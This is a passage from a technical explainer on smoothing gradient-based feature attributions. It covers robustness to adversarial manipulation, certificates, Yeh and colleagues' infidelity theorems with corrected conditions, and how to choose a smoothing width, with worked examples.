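Such searches succeed against unsmoothed explanations. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes how Ghorbani and colleagues found small changes to images that greatly distorted several kinds of gradient-based heat map without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the distortion with top-K overlap, the number of the K highest-scoring features that are still in the top K after the attack. Such distortion can matter in practice because, as Levine and colleagues note, medical researchers have used gradient maps to highlight signs of retinal disease in photographs of the eye.

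*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) attributes this vulnerability to curvature. An attacker wants to change the gradient's direction while keeping the model's output almost constant, and the direction can change quickly where the surface of constant output bends sharply. In a ReLU network, all the bending happens at the kinks. The paper proposes computing explanations on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces every ReLU. A parameter β controls how sharply softplus bends, and the paper derives an upper limit on manipulation that is proportional to β, so lowering β tightens the limit.

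This remedy, β-smoothing, is closely related to SmoothGrad, and the paper proves a relation between the two for a network with one layer. For example, the gradient of a single ReLU is a step from 0 to 1. Averaging this step over noise from a logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails, gives exactly the gradient of softplus, and wider noise corresponds to a lower β. The two methods differ in deeper networks because β-smoothing rounds off the kinks in every layer, while SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input.

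An attacker who knows about the smoothing could target the smoothed explanation directly. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* tested such attacks and found that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing were still substantially more robust than their unsmoothed counterparts. This matters more than resistance to an attack designed for the plain gradient, because a defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of it offers little security.

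Other tests also suggest that averaging makes explanations more robust. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked three kinds of explanation and compared how well the top-ranked features held up. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were more robust than the plain gradient for most, but not all, of the models. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* averaged explanations of already trained image models over a uniform kernel, much as Yeh and colleagues do, and found that this consistently improved robustness. It also found that the smoothness of a model's decision surface is related to whether an attack on one explanation method also works on others, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which method is in use.

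Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, reached a less favourable conclusion after a broad evaluation of smoothing methods. They found smoothed explanations robust mainly against additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes still manipulated the explanations. Smoothed explanations were also worse than the plain gradient in some settings, though better in others.

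One reason to expect this weakness is that all of the limits above depend on the numerical distance between two inputs, and two images can look alike yet be far apart by that measure. For example, if a white vertical stroke on a black background is one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of about 6.3. That is more than 20 times the distance at which the Lipschitz limit stops being useful for τ = 0.115, although a viewer would hardly notice the move. A good explanation should move with the stroke, so a change in the scores is evidence of manipulation only if it goes beyond what the movement justifies.

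So far we have assumed that the attacker changes the input but not the model. Theorem 4.1 holds for any model f, including one built to produce misleading explanations, so stability does not protect against a dishonest model owner.

### Certificates

A failed attack shows only that one search did not find a way to manipulate the explanation. A certificate is a proof that no shift of the input up to a given length can change an explanation by more than a stated amount. Levine and colleagues derive one for the top-K overlap by extending a result about classifiers that average over Gaussian noise.

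They start from a base explanation with scores between 0 and 1. Let N be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a feature has a smoothed score of s, a shift of length ρ cannot push that score below N(N⁻¹(s) − ρ/τ) or above N(N⁻¹(s) + ρ/τ). A feature with score s therefore stays ahead of one with score t whenever

N(N⁻¹(s) − 2ρ/τ) ≥ t.

For example, with τ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, a feature with a smoothed score of 0.9 stays ahead of every feature that scores 0.81 or less.

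This gives a guarantee about the top K. If the i-th ranked feature is certain to stay ahead of the feature ranked 2K − i, then at least i of the original top K must remain in the top K. The largest such i gives the strongest guarantee. If some feature originally ranked 2K − i or lower enters the new top K, the first i features are all still ahead of it, so they are in the new top K too. If no such feature enters, any new features must come from the K − i − 1 features ranked K + 1 to 2K − i − 1, so more than i of the original features remain.

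Applying this to SmoothGrad itself did not work. The proof needs scores between 0 and 1, so Levine and colleagues took absolute values of the gradient before averaging and divided by the largest. With the usual 50 samples and an ImageNet image of 150,528 colour values, sampling error alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between two scores. Using 8,192 samples reduces the possible error in each score from 0.395 to 0.031, but the guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

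They then changed the base explanation. Sparsified SmoothGrad gives a score of 1 to a fixed share of the features, for instance the 10% with the largest absolute gradients, and 0 to the rest. After averaging, a feature's score is the share of noisy copies in which it was in the top 10%. This version produced useful certificates on ImageNet, and its heat maps looked about as good as SmoothGrad's.

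A variant that keeps more of the original scores helps explain the difference. It sets the lowest scores to zero and scales the rest, but certificates remained nearly empty unless it also capped the largest scores. Capping just the top 1% brought the results close to those of the fully sparsified version. The problem is therefore probably a few extreme gradients. Dividing by the largest one pushes nearly all the other scores towards zero, which leaves gaps too small to certify.

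The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image. Levine and colleagues report their comparison of sparsification levels for ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker with that budget could change at most 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one step each. The guarantee also requires 8,192 gradient calls per explanation, about 41 times as many as in the 2019 experiments of Yeh and colleagues. It covers only the stability of the ranking, so an explanation that always marked the same pixels would receive a perfect certificate. The sparsified scores have no sign or size, so they do not predict how the output will change, which is what infidelity tests.

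Levine and colleagues describe a certificate by Lee and colleagues (2019) for the plain gradient of a ReLU network. It gives the distance within which the gradient stays exactly the same because the input remains inside one linear region. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.95), this distance is 0.035, measured from the input to the line x₁ = x₂. The certificate requires no averaging, but it depends on the network's structure, and the distance shrinks to zero as the input approaches a kink. The smoothing certificate works for any model and any bounded base explanation.

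Later work has made the guarantees more specific. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) studies the uniform kernel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels, where earlier methods gave one bound for the whole image. It treats an explanation like the output of a segmentation model, which assigns a label to every pixel, and takes a majority vote for each pixel over noisy copies of the image. By the standard result for a vote between two labels, a label that wins a share p of the votes will not change under any shift shorter than τN⁻¹(p). With τ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, that length is 0.32. A viewer can then see which parts of the heat map are guaranteed.

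Some papers use "stability" for a different property, and their certificates do not limit max-sensitivity. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), an explanation is stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added to the ones the explanation selects as important. The heat map could still change completely between two similar images.

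To guarantee this property, the paper smooths the classifier by averaging its outputs over copies of the input with randomly masked features. It proves that additive noise, the kind SmoothGrad uses, cannot provide the same guarantee. It also compares the two methods on 250 ImageNet images, using versions of a Vision Transformer and the top 25% of features according to SHAP. Explanations withstood the addition of at least one feature more often with masking than with additive noise.

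In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that such methods rely on heavy smoothing of the classifier and often give overly cautious guarantees. They replace the all-or-nothing requirement with a probability that the prediction survives, which they estimate by sampling. Their method works with any model and any attribution method, and does not require smoothing. They still find mild smoothing worthwhile because it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability than the heavy smoothing that earlier certificates needed.

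## Why can averaging lower infidelity as well?

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues construct a toy function whose gradient is unstable and unfaithful for the same reason. It has two features, a and b. Let m be the difference between them, |a − b|, rounded down to a whole number. Then

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − m/2 if m is even,

f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (m + 1)/2 if m is odd.

(The paper doesn't mention the rounding, but its example values are correct only with it.)

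Suppose a is the larger feature. The gradient is (1, 0) when m is even and (0, 1) when m is odd. If a stays fixed while b rises, the output stays level for one unit of b, rises over the next, and keeps alternating, so overall it rises half as fast as b. The function is the average of its two features plus a ripple between 0 and 0.5.

At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that b is irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Infidelity subtracts the test perturbation I from the input, so this change corresponds to I = (0, −4) and a fall in output of −2. The gradient predicts a fall of 0, so its squared error is 4. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives (0.5, 0.5), which predicts a fall of −2, so the squared error is 0.

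Yeh and colleagues get this average with a uniform kernel over "an enormous ball", but a much smaller ball is enough. The staircase repeats every two units, so a uniform kernel of radius 1 gives exactly (0.5, 0.5) wherever the features differ by at least 2. Even a radius of 0.2 changes the gradient at (20, 11.9) to (0.72, 0.28) and cuts the squared error from 4 to 0.77.

The error of zero is partly luck, because a change of 4 covers two whole steps. But the ripple is the only source of error for (0.5, 0.5), so its predictions are never off by more than 0.5, and its infidelity is at most 0.25 for any distribution of test perturbations. The gradient's infidelity has no such limit. The gradient is more accurate only for small changes. For instance, lowering b by 0.5 leaves the output at 16, as the gradient predicts, while (0.5, 0.5) predicts a fall of 0.25.

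### An unstable explanation must be wrong somewhere nearby

At (20, 12.1), just across the edge of a step, the gradient is (0, 1). For the same test perturbation, it now predicts a fall of −4, but the actual fall is still −2. The shift of 0.2 changed the predicted fall by 4 and left the actual fall unchanged, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong, and in this case both are.

Theorem C.1 of Yeh and colleagues generalises this argument. It uses three quantities:

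- A is the largest change in the predicted fall IᵀΦ when the input shifts by at most r. The change is an average of absolute values over the test perturbations.
- B is the largest change in the output f(x) under such a shift.
- B′ is the largest change in the output at the altered input, f(x − I), again averaged over the test perturbations.

The theorem states that somewhere within distance r of x, the explanation's infidelity is at least ((A − B − B′)/2)².

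Under the shift that produces A, the predicted fall changes by A on average, while the actual fall, f(x) − f(x − I), changes by at most B + B′. The average absolute errors before and after the shift must therefore add up to at least A − B − B′, so one of them is at least half of that. A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the infidelity at that point is at least (A − B − B′)²/4. In the toy example with r = 0.2, A is 4 and B and B′ are both 0.2, so the infidelity must be at least 3.24 somewhere nearby. It is 4 at both of the points above.

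The theorem holds only if A is at least B + B′, but this condition is missing from its statement. For example, the constant explanation (0.5, 0.5) has A = 0, so the formula gives a minimum infidelity of (−0.2)² = 0.04, but the actual infidelity for this perturbation is zero at every nearby input. An unstable explanation of a stable model must therefore be unfaithful somewhere, but a stable explanation may or may not be faithful.

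Yeh and colleagues' derivation shows only that A is at most max-sensitivity times the average length of I, although they say that max-sensitivity approximates A. An explanation can have high max-sensitivity and a small A if its scores jump only for features that the test perturbations don't change. For example, if every perturbation changes only b, the score for a can jump by any amount without affecting any prediction.

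*How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, compared the sensitivity of the gradient explanation with that of the model's output, using a two-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. In relative terms, the gradient was 3 to 14 times as sensitive as the output, depending on the radius. The theorem requires this kind of mismatch, though its A and B depend on the test perturbation and so differ from the sensitivities measured here.

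### What smoothing has to move towards

Theorem C.1 shows that an unstable explanation has a fault, but not that averaging repairs it. For that we need to know what the best explanation would be. The predicted fall IᵀΦ is linear in the scores and infidelity is a mean squared error, so minimising it is a least-squares regression of the actual falls on the test perturbations. Setting the derivative to zero gives the infidelity-optimal explanation, which is Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues:

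Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀ IG(x, I)].

Here IG(x, I) stands for integrated gradients in local form, with x − I as the baseline. By completeness, Iᵀ IG(x, I) equals the actual fall f(x) − f(x − I). The formula therefore simplifies to the version that Sarpong and Commey give, which uses only the model's outputs:

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

In the published reviews of Yeh and colleagues, a NeurIPS referee called this "the straightforward solution of a quadratic minimization". That is fair, but the quadratic also describes every other explanation:

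INFD(Φ) = INFD(Φ*) + (Φ − Φ*)ᵀ E[IIᵀ] (Φ − Φ*).

There is no cross term because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the variables it uses, here the components of I. The first term is the infidelity that no set of scores can avoid, since the model isn't linear. The second is the mean squared difference between the falls predicted by Φ and those predicted by Φ*. Smoothing lowers infidelity at x exactly when it reduces this second term.

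A difference between two explanations affects infidelity only if the test perturbations reveal it. With a fixed baseline there is only one perturbation, so E[IIᵀ] has rank one and no inverse, as the same referee suspected. Many explanations then share the lowest infidelity, which is why (7, −6) could be perfect for the product x₁x₂. The quadratic formula still holds, with any of the tied explanations as Φ*.

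Under the earlier feature-removal test, the best explanation of x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is (⅔, ⅔), with an infidelity of 1/9. The gradient's infidelity is 1/3, so the avoidable part is 2/9. Smoothing doesn't change this gradient, so it removes none of the avoidable part.

Smoothing works better for the maximum of two features. At (1, 0.95), removing the first feature lowers the output by 0.05, removing the second has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 1. The best explanation is about (0.37, 0.33), with an infidelity of 0.100. The gradient (1, 0) has an infidelity of 0.301, mostly because it predicts that removing the first feature will lower the output by 1. Smoothing the gradient with a uniform kernel of radius 0.2 gives (0.62, 0.38) and an infidelity of 0.151. This closes about three-quarters of the gap between the gradient's infidelity and the best explanation's, even though the kernel doesn't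 depend on which features the test will remove.

Smoothing can also reach the optimum exactly. If the test perturbation is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the formula for Φ* reduces to SmoothGrad with τ = σ. For other perturbations and kernels, smoothing doesn't match Φ* in this way, and any improvement must come from how errors combine in an average.

### Errors that cancel

For a single test perturbation I, the explanation at each neighbour z predicts that the model's output will fall by IᵀΦ(f, z). Because these predictions are linear in the scores, the smoothed explanation predicts the weighted average of these falls.

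For any set of numbers, the mean squared distance from a target equals the squared distance of their mean from the target plus their variance. Taking the actual fall at x as the target, and averaging over the test perturbations, gives an exact formula:

INFD(Φ_k, f, x) = ∫ E[(IᵀΦ(f, z) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²] k(x, z) dz − E[Var_z(IᵀΦ(f, z))].

The integral is the average infidelity of the neighbours' explanations when each is used to explain x. The smoothed explanation's infidelity is this average minus the last term, the variance of the neighbours' predictions, which measures how much they disagree. Because variance cannot be negative, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is never higher than the average. Unlike Theorem 4.1, the formula doesn't need a shift-invariant kernel.

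In the staircase example with a wide kernel, half of the neighbours predict a change of 0 and half predict −4, while the actual change is −2. Each prediction has a squared error of 4, but the variance of the predictions is also 4, so their average has no error.

For the maximum at (1, 0.95), about 62% of neighbours have the explanation (1, 0), which has an infidelity of 0.301 when tested at this input. The other 38% have (0, 1), with an infidelity of 0.303. The explanations' predictions have a variance of 0.150, so the smoothed explanation's infidelity is 0.151, about half that of either explanation.

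This cancellation depends on some predictions being too high and others too low. For the levelled-off curve 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 0.993. Neighbours within 0.2 predict falls of between 0.01 and 0.09, all far too small. Their variance is only 0.0005, and smoothing reduces infidelity from 0.921 to just 0.909. Most of that small gain comes from the steeper gradient at the neighbours to the left, not from cancellation.

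### Smoothing as an ensemble

Machine-learning researchers know this effect from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Another referee told Yeh and colleagues that smoothing seemed to be a form of ensembling and that the paper should say so. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) prove the variance formula for any weighted average of explanations and for a class of squared-error measures that includes infidelity. They relate it to a decomposition that Krogh and Vedelsby published for ensembles in 1994, and they list SmoothGrad among the methods that already aggregate explanations internally.

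Their experiments combine different explanation methods at one input, instead of one method at many inputs, but the same arithmetic applies. On ResNet18, an image classifier, seven methods had an average infidelity of 3.19 on ImageNet images. Averaging their explanations with equal weights gave an infidelity of 2.93, while the best single method, SmoothGrad, scored 2.92. On all five models, the averaged explanation had lower infidelity than the methods' average score, as the formula requires, but never lower than the best method's score.

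Decker and colleagues then chose the weights separately for each prediction to minimise infidelity, which lowered the ResNet18 figure to 2.60. A smoothing kernel sets the weights by distance alone, without taking infidelity into account. Decker and colleagues also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods may carry over to the combination, as happens with the levelled-off curve.

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) makes a similar case for averaging different explanation methods, but its theory measures error against a hypothetical "true" explanation that nobody can observe. Infidelity instead measures error against the fall in the model's output, which anyone with access to the model can compute.

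The comparison with ensembles is limited because the models in an ordinary ensemble are all trained to predict the same thing, whereas a neighbour's explanation describes the model at a different input. If the model behaves differently there, an explanation that is right at the neighbour z may be wrong at x. Smoothing therefore improves on the base explanation at x only if the variance of the predictions is larger than the extra infidelity from using the neighbours' explanations at x. For the gradient of x₁x₂, the two are equal, which is why smoothing changes nothing.

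The variance formula also helps in choosing how many samples to draw. Averaging over n randomly drawn neighbours gives an expected infidelity equal to that of the exact smoothed explanation plus the variance divided by n. For the maximum at (1, 0.95), this is 0.151 + 0.150/n. A single neighbour gives 0.301, which is no improvement, but ten give 0.166 and 200 give 0.152. Ten samples therefore achieve 90% of the possible reduction, although the individual scores are still noisy.

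### Theorem 4.2

The variance formula tests every neighbour's explanation at x. The main theorem of Yeh and colleagues on infidelity instead uses the neighbours' ordinary infidelity, with each explanation tested at its own input. The step from one to the other needs three averages, taken over both the neighbours and the test perturbations:

- J is the mean squared error of the neighbours' explanations when tested at x. It is the integral in the variance formula.
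- N is the mean squared error of the same explanations when each is tested at its own input, ∫ INFD(Φ, f, z) k(x, z) dz.
- D is the mean squared difference between the actual fall at a neighbour, f(z) − f(z − I), and the actual fall at x, f(x) − f(x − I).

From these, Yeh and colleagues define two constants:

C₁ = the maximum of D/J over all x,

C₂ = the maximum of INFD(Φ_k, f, x)/J over all x.

C₁ compares how much the model's behaviour varies across the neighbourhood with how wrong the neighbours' explanations are at x. It is small when the model responds similarly to perturbations throughout the neighbourhood but the explanations vary. C₂ is the share of the error that remains after averaging. By the variance formula, this share equals 1 − variance/J at each x, so C₂ is never more than 1. It is well below 1 when the neighbours' errors have different signs.

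Theorem 4.2 then states that

INFD(Φ_k, f, x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × ∫ INFD(Φ, f, z) k(x, z) dz.

Write p for the fall that a neighbour's explanation predicts, g_z for the actual fall at that neighbour and g_x for the actual fall at x. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Rewrite the error at x in terms of the error at the neighbour: (p − g_x)² = (p − g_z)² + 2(p − g_x)(g_z − g_x) − (g_z − g_x)². Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger.
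2. Average over neighbours and perturbations. The left-hand side becomes J and the first term on the right becomes N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product (p − g_x)(g_z − g_x) is at most √(JD), which is at most √C₁ J. So J ≤ N + 2√C₁ J.
3. Collect the terms in J and divide, which gives J ≤ N/(1 − 2√C₁).
4. By the definition of C₂, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most C₂J. Substituting the limit on J gives the theorem.

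### The condition on C₁

Step 3 divides by 1 − 2√C₁, which is valid only if the divisor is positive, so C₁ must be below 1/4. The paper's theorem instead requires C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), and its proof requires C₁ < 1/√2. At C₁ = 0.7 the divisor is −0.67, so the theorem would put a negative upper limit on a mean squared error, which is impossible unless all the terms are zero.

A small change to the proof allows a wider range of C₁ and gives a tighter limit. Yeh and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows from the triangle inequality for root mean squares, √J ≤ √N + √D. Since D is at most C₁J, this gives √J (1 − √C₁) ≤ √N, and so

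INFD(Φ_k, f, x) ≤ C₂/(1 − √C₁)² × ∫ INFD(Φ, f, z) k(x, z) dz, for C₁ below 1.

Keeping the term that step 1 drops leads to the same result, but with a larger divisor. The new divisor is (1 − √C₁)² = 1 − 2√C₁ + C₁, which exceeds the original by C₁. At C₁ = 0.16, for example, the factor in front of the integral falls from 5C₂ to about 2.8C₂. If √C₁ + √C₂ is below 1, the new factor is also below 1, so smoothing gives lower infidelity than the neighbours' average.

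The definitions take a maximum over all inputs, which also weakens the theorem. For max(x₁, x₂) with a uniform kernel, every neighbour of an input far from the line x₁ = x₂ has the same gradient. Averaging then removes no error at that input, so C₂ is 1 and the theorem can't show an improvement anywhere. But x is the only input being explained in the four steps, so both constants can be replaced by their values at x, which makes the limit specific to that input.

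With the local values, the theorem gives a useful answer for the maximum at (1, 0.95). The perturbations are again the three feature removals, each subtracted unchanged from every neighbour, and the kernel radius is 0.2. C₁ is then 0.026 and C₂ is 0.50.

| Quantity at (1, 0.95) | Value |
|---|---|
| Infidelity of the gradient | 0.301 |
| Neighbours' gradients, each tested at its own input (N) | 0.239 |
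| Limit on the smoothed gradient's infidelity, original factor | 0.177 |
| Limit on the smoothed gradient's infidelity, tighter factor | 0.170 |
| Infidelity of the smoothed gradient | 0.151 |

With faint Gaussian noise (σ = 0.01) at the same input, smoothing instead raises the gradient's infidelity, from practically zero to 0.00003. The noise hardly ever carries the input across the line, so the gradient is already almost perfect. C₁ is now about 0.98, so the original theorem no longer applies, and the tighter factor is in the thousands. This is because the neighbours' gradients are nearly all accurate at their own inputs, so almost all of their error at x comes from differences in the model's behaviour, which makes D nearly as large as J. The theorem can guarantee an improvement only where the base explanation's own errors are large compared with those differences.

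### What the theorem leaves open

Even when the factor is below 1, the theorem compares the smoothed explanation with the average infidelity of the base explanation at neighbouring inputs, but a user wants to know whether smoothing beats the base explanation at x. Yeh and colleagues connect the two comparisons by saying that the neighbours' average and the infidelity at x are "usually very close". In the feature-removal example, the neighbours' average is 0.239 and the infidelity at x is 0.301, so the difference happens to favour smoothing. In the faint-noise example, the neighbours' average is hundreds of times the infidelity at x, because some neighbours lie right next to the line.

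Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that smoothing does not worsen an explanation's infidelity under the paper's stated conditions. This is too strong, because the stated condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, doesn't even ensure that the factor is positive. The corrected condition ensures that it is positive, but not that it is below 1, and a factor below 1 still wouldn't show that smoothing does not worsen infidelity at x.

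The first referee considered the theorem sound but thought it would have more impact if it went further, and asked Yeh and colleagues whether C₁ and C₂ "can be estimated in practice". They can be estimated at a single input by sampling neighbours and perturbations, which gives estimates of J, D and the smoothed explanation's infidelity using only explanations and model outputs. A finite sample of inputs cannot establish the maximum over all inputs, because an unsampled input could be worse.

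The local estimate has little practical use, however, because the numerator of C₂ is the infidelity of the smoothed explanation, which the theorem is meant to limit. Anyone who has computed that infidelity can compute one more explanation and compare it directly with the base explanation's infidelity at x, without using the theorem.

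## How much smoothing is right, and when does it hurt?

Yeh and colleagues smoothed the gradient on MNIST with uniform kernels of increasing radius, from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A moderate radius therefore improved both measures, though the least sensitive explanations were not the most faithful.

The upper end of that range is extreme. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 2.0 gives noise with a standard deviation of 1.15 per pixel, more than the difference between black and white, and puts 75% of the noisy pixel values outside the valid range. A noisy copy of a digit is typically at a distance of 32 from the original, farther than an all-black image is from an all-white one (28). At 0.2, the radius in the main experiments, the typical distance is 3.2.

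Infidelity falls while the neighbours' errors mostly cancel, and rises once the neighbours are so far away that the model responds differently there. The rise probably comes from worsening relative sizes of the scores rather than from the scores shrinking overall, because Yeh and colleagues' standard procedure rescales each explanation to its best fit before computing infidelity. Sampling error may also contribute, since wider kernels average over more varied gradients and so need more samples. But if every explanation used fresh noise, sampling error would have raised sensitivity too, so the steady fall in sensitivity is evidence against this.

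### For Gaussian tests, the best width is the width of the test

There is one kind of test for which the best width is known exactly. Let the test perturbation I be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every feature. The infidelity-optimal explanation is

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

and it simplifies in three steps:

1. E[IIᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, so its inverse just divides by σ².
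2. f(x) is a constant and I averages to zero, so the term E[I f(x)] vanishes. Writing ε for −I, which has the same distribution, leaves Φ* = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ².
3. Stein's lemma turns this into an average gradient: E[ε f(x + ε)] = σ² E[∇f(x + ε)]. The lemma is integration by parts. The Gaussian density's slope at ε is −ε/σ² times the density itself, so multiplying f by ε has the same effect, on average, as differentiating f and multiplying by σ².

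The result, Φ* = E[∇f(x + ε)], is SmoothGrad with τ = σ. No other set of scores predicts the effect of this noise better.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree. Both equal Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a is a Gaussian sample around x and Σ is its covariance matrix. When the noise is independent across features with variance τ², a feature's score is its covariance with the output, divided by τ². C-LIME also fits an intercept, while under infidelity the predicted fall must be zero when the input doesn't change. The slopes are the same either way here because the noise is centred on x.

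The theorem allows any invertible Σ. If the test noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, the optimal smoothing noise has the same correlations.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. For example, if f(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at every width, but C-LIME at x = 0 gives 0.40/τ. The theorem covers neural networks with ReLU or similar units, which have no jumps, but not decision trees, whose outputs change only at jumps.

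### A worked example

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(10x) is a straight line with a ripple. The figures below come from direct calculation, not a published experiment. The gradient is 1 + cos(10x), which is 2 at x = 0, although the function rises by only 1 per unit over longer distances. Smoothing the gradient there with Gaussian noise of width τ gives a score of 1 + e^(−50τ²), which falls from 2 towards 1 as the kernel widens.

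For a test with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a score φ has infidelity

σ² (φ − 1 − e^(−50σ²))² + 0.005 (1 − e^(−200σ²)) − σ² e^(−100σ²).

Only the first term depends on the score, and it is zero when τ = σ.

| Smoothing width τ | Smoothed gradient at 0 | Infidelity, σ = 0.05 | Infidelity, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 2.00 | 0.000055 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 1.88 | 0.000020 | 0.027 |
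| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.00021 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.0014 | 0.0043 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |

With σ = 0.2, the test noise covers much of the ripple's wavelength of 0.63, so the slope the ripple adds at x = 0 is mostly misleading. Every kernel width improves on the plain gradient, and a very wide kernel is almost as good as the best one. With σ = 0.05, the test stays close to x = 0, where the ripple doubles the slope. Smoothing then helps only up to a width of about 0.073, and a very wide kernel has about 36 times the infidelity of the plain gradient.

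Like the last two columns, the MNIST curve falls and then rises. The example also shows that the rise can be steep or barely noticeable for the same model and input, depending on the test.

Optimal rescaling, as in the 2019 experiments, would remove all of these differences, because any non-zero score for a single feature can be rescaled to the best one. The differences return with a second feature. For x₁ + 0.1 sin(10x₁) + x₂ at the origin, the gradient is (2, 1) and a very wide kernel gives (1, 1). Rescaling cannot change the ratio between the two scores. At σ = 0.05, smoothing helps up to a width of 0.071 in this example, almost the same as before.

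### The √2 rule

Both break-even points are close to √2 × 0.05 = 0.0707. This follows from the Taylor series for the smoothed gradient. For small widths,

Φ_k ≈ ∇f(x) + (τ²/2) L,

where L is the sum of the gradient's second derivatives over all features. The optimum is the same expression with σ in place of τ. The smoothed gradient therefore differs from the optimum by (τ² − σ²)L/2, and the plain gradient differs from it by σ²L/2 in size. Smoothing helps when the first difference is smaller, which means τ² < 2σ², or τ < √2σ.

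The avoidable part of infidelity is proportional to the square of these differences, so smoothing multiplies it by (τ²/σ² − 1)². A width of τ = σ/2 removes 44% of the avoidable infidelity and a width of 0.8σ removes 87%, but a width of 2σ multiplies it by nine. Smoothing too little is therefore safer than smoothing too much when σ is small and uncertain.

For a uniform kernel of radius r, the noise variance is r²/3, so the best radius is about 1.7σ and the break-even radius is about 2.4σ. Both radii are also approximations for small widths.

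The rule assumes that the model curves gently over the distances involved, as the sine function does when σ = 0.05 but not when σ = 0.2. ReLU networks bend only at kinks, where the Taylor series doesn't apply, but we can calculate the effect for a single ReLU exactly. Smoothing the gradient helps only up to a width of 1.08σ at an input 3σ from the kink, 1.18σ at 2σ, and 2.1σ at 1σ. Within 0.67σ of the kink, every width helps. A network with many kinks at different distances mixes these cases, so √2σ is only a rough guide to where harm begins. The optimum at τ = σ is exact for both kinds of model.

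### No width suits every test

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure, local function approximation. The procedure takes a class of simple models, a distribution of noise around the input and a loss, and finds the model in that class with the lowest average loss. All eight methods use linear models, and the coefficients of the resulting model are the explanation.

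SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise and a loss that compares gradients. Its solution is the mean gradient, which is the vector w that minimizes the average of ‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖². C-LIME uses the same noise but compares outputs. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise goes to zero. Integrated gradients scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, while KernelSHAP switches features on and off. Guided backpropagation is outside the framework, so smoothing it doesn't solve this kind of fitting problem.

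Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least d. To prove this, they find an input where the explanation's loss is at least d and build a neighbourhood that includes it.

This theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It follows almost directly from the definition of d, and the neighbourhood where the explanation does badly may be one that nobody cares about. For the rippled line with squared error, the best linear model is g(x) = x, which is never wrong by more than 0.1, so d is 0.01. The theorem therefore implies only that every explanation has a squared error of at least 0.01 somewhere. The table above is more useful for choosing a width, since it shows that τ = 0.2 is optimal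 for one test but has 70 times the lowest possible infidelity on the other.

Han and colleagues tested each method by either setting the features it ranked lowest to zero or adding Gaussian noise to them. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with Gaussian noise, while LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and two other methods did best when the features were set to zero. But those five methods produce scores on the global scale, whereas SmoothGrad and the gradient produce local ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the test perturbation from the effect of the scale. It also can't show which smoothing width is best, because SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations.

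### What the MNIST test rewards

Matching the kernel to the test noise is optimal only when the noise is Gaussian and centred on x. If the test noise for a single feature is uniform between −r and r, integration by parts shows that the optimal explanation is still an average of gradients, but with weights proportional to r² − ε², which fall to zero at the edges. A uniform kernel of radius r therefore gives too much weight to distant neighbours.

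The MNIST sweep is further from the ideal case. Under its noisy-baseline test, I = x − (x₀ + ε) with an all-black x₀, the altered input x − I is a noisy black image, not a noisy copy of the digit. If ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and f_σ is the model smoothed with that noise, the formula for Φ* becomes

Φ* = ∇f_σ(x₀) + (x − x₀) × [f(x) − f_σ(x₀) − (x − x₀)ᵀ∇f_σ(x₀)] / (σ² + ‖x − x₀‖²).

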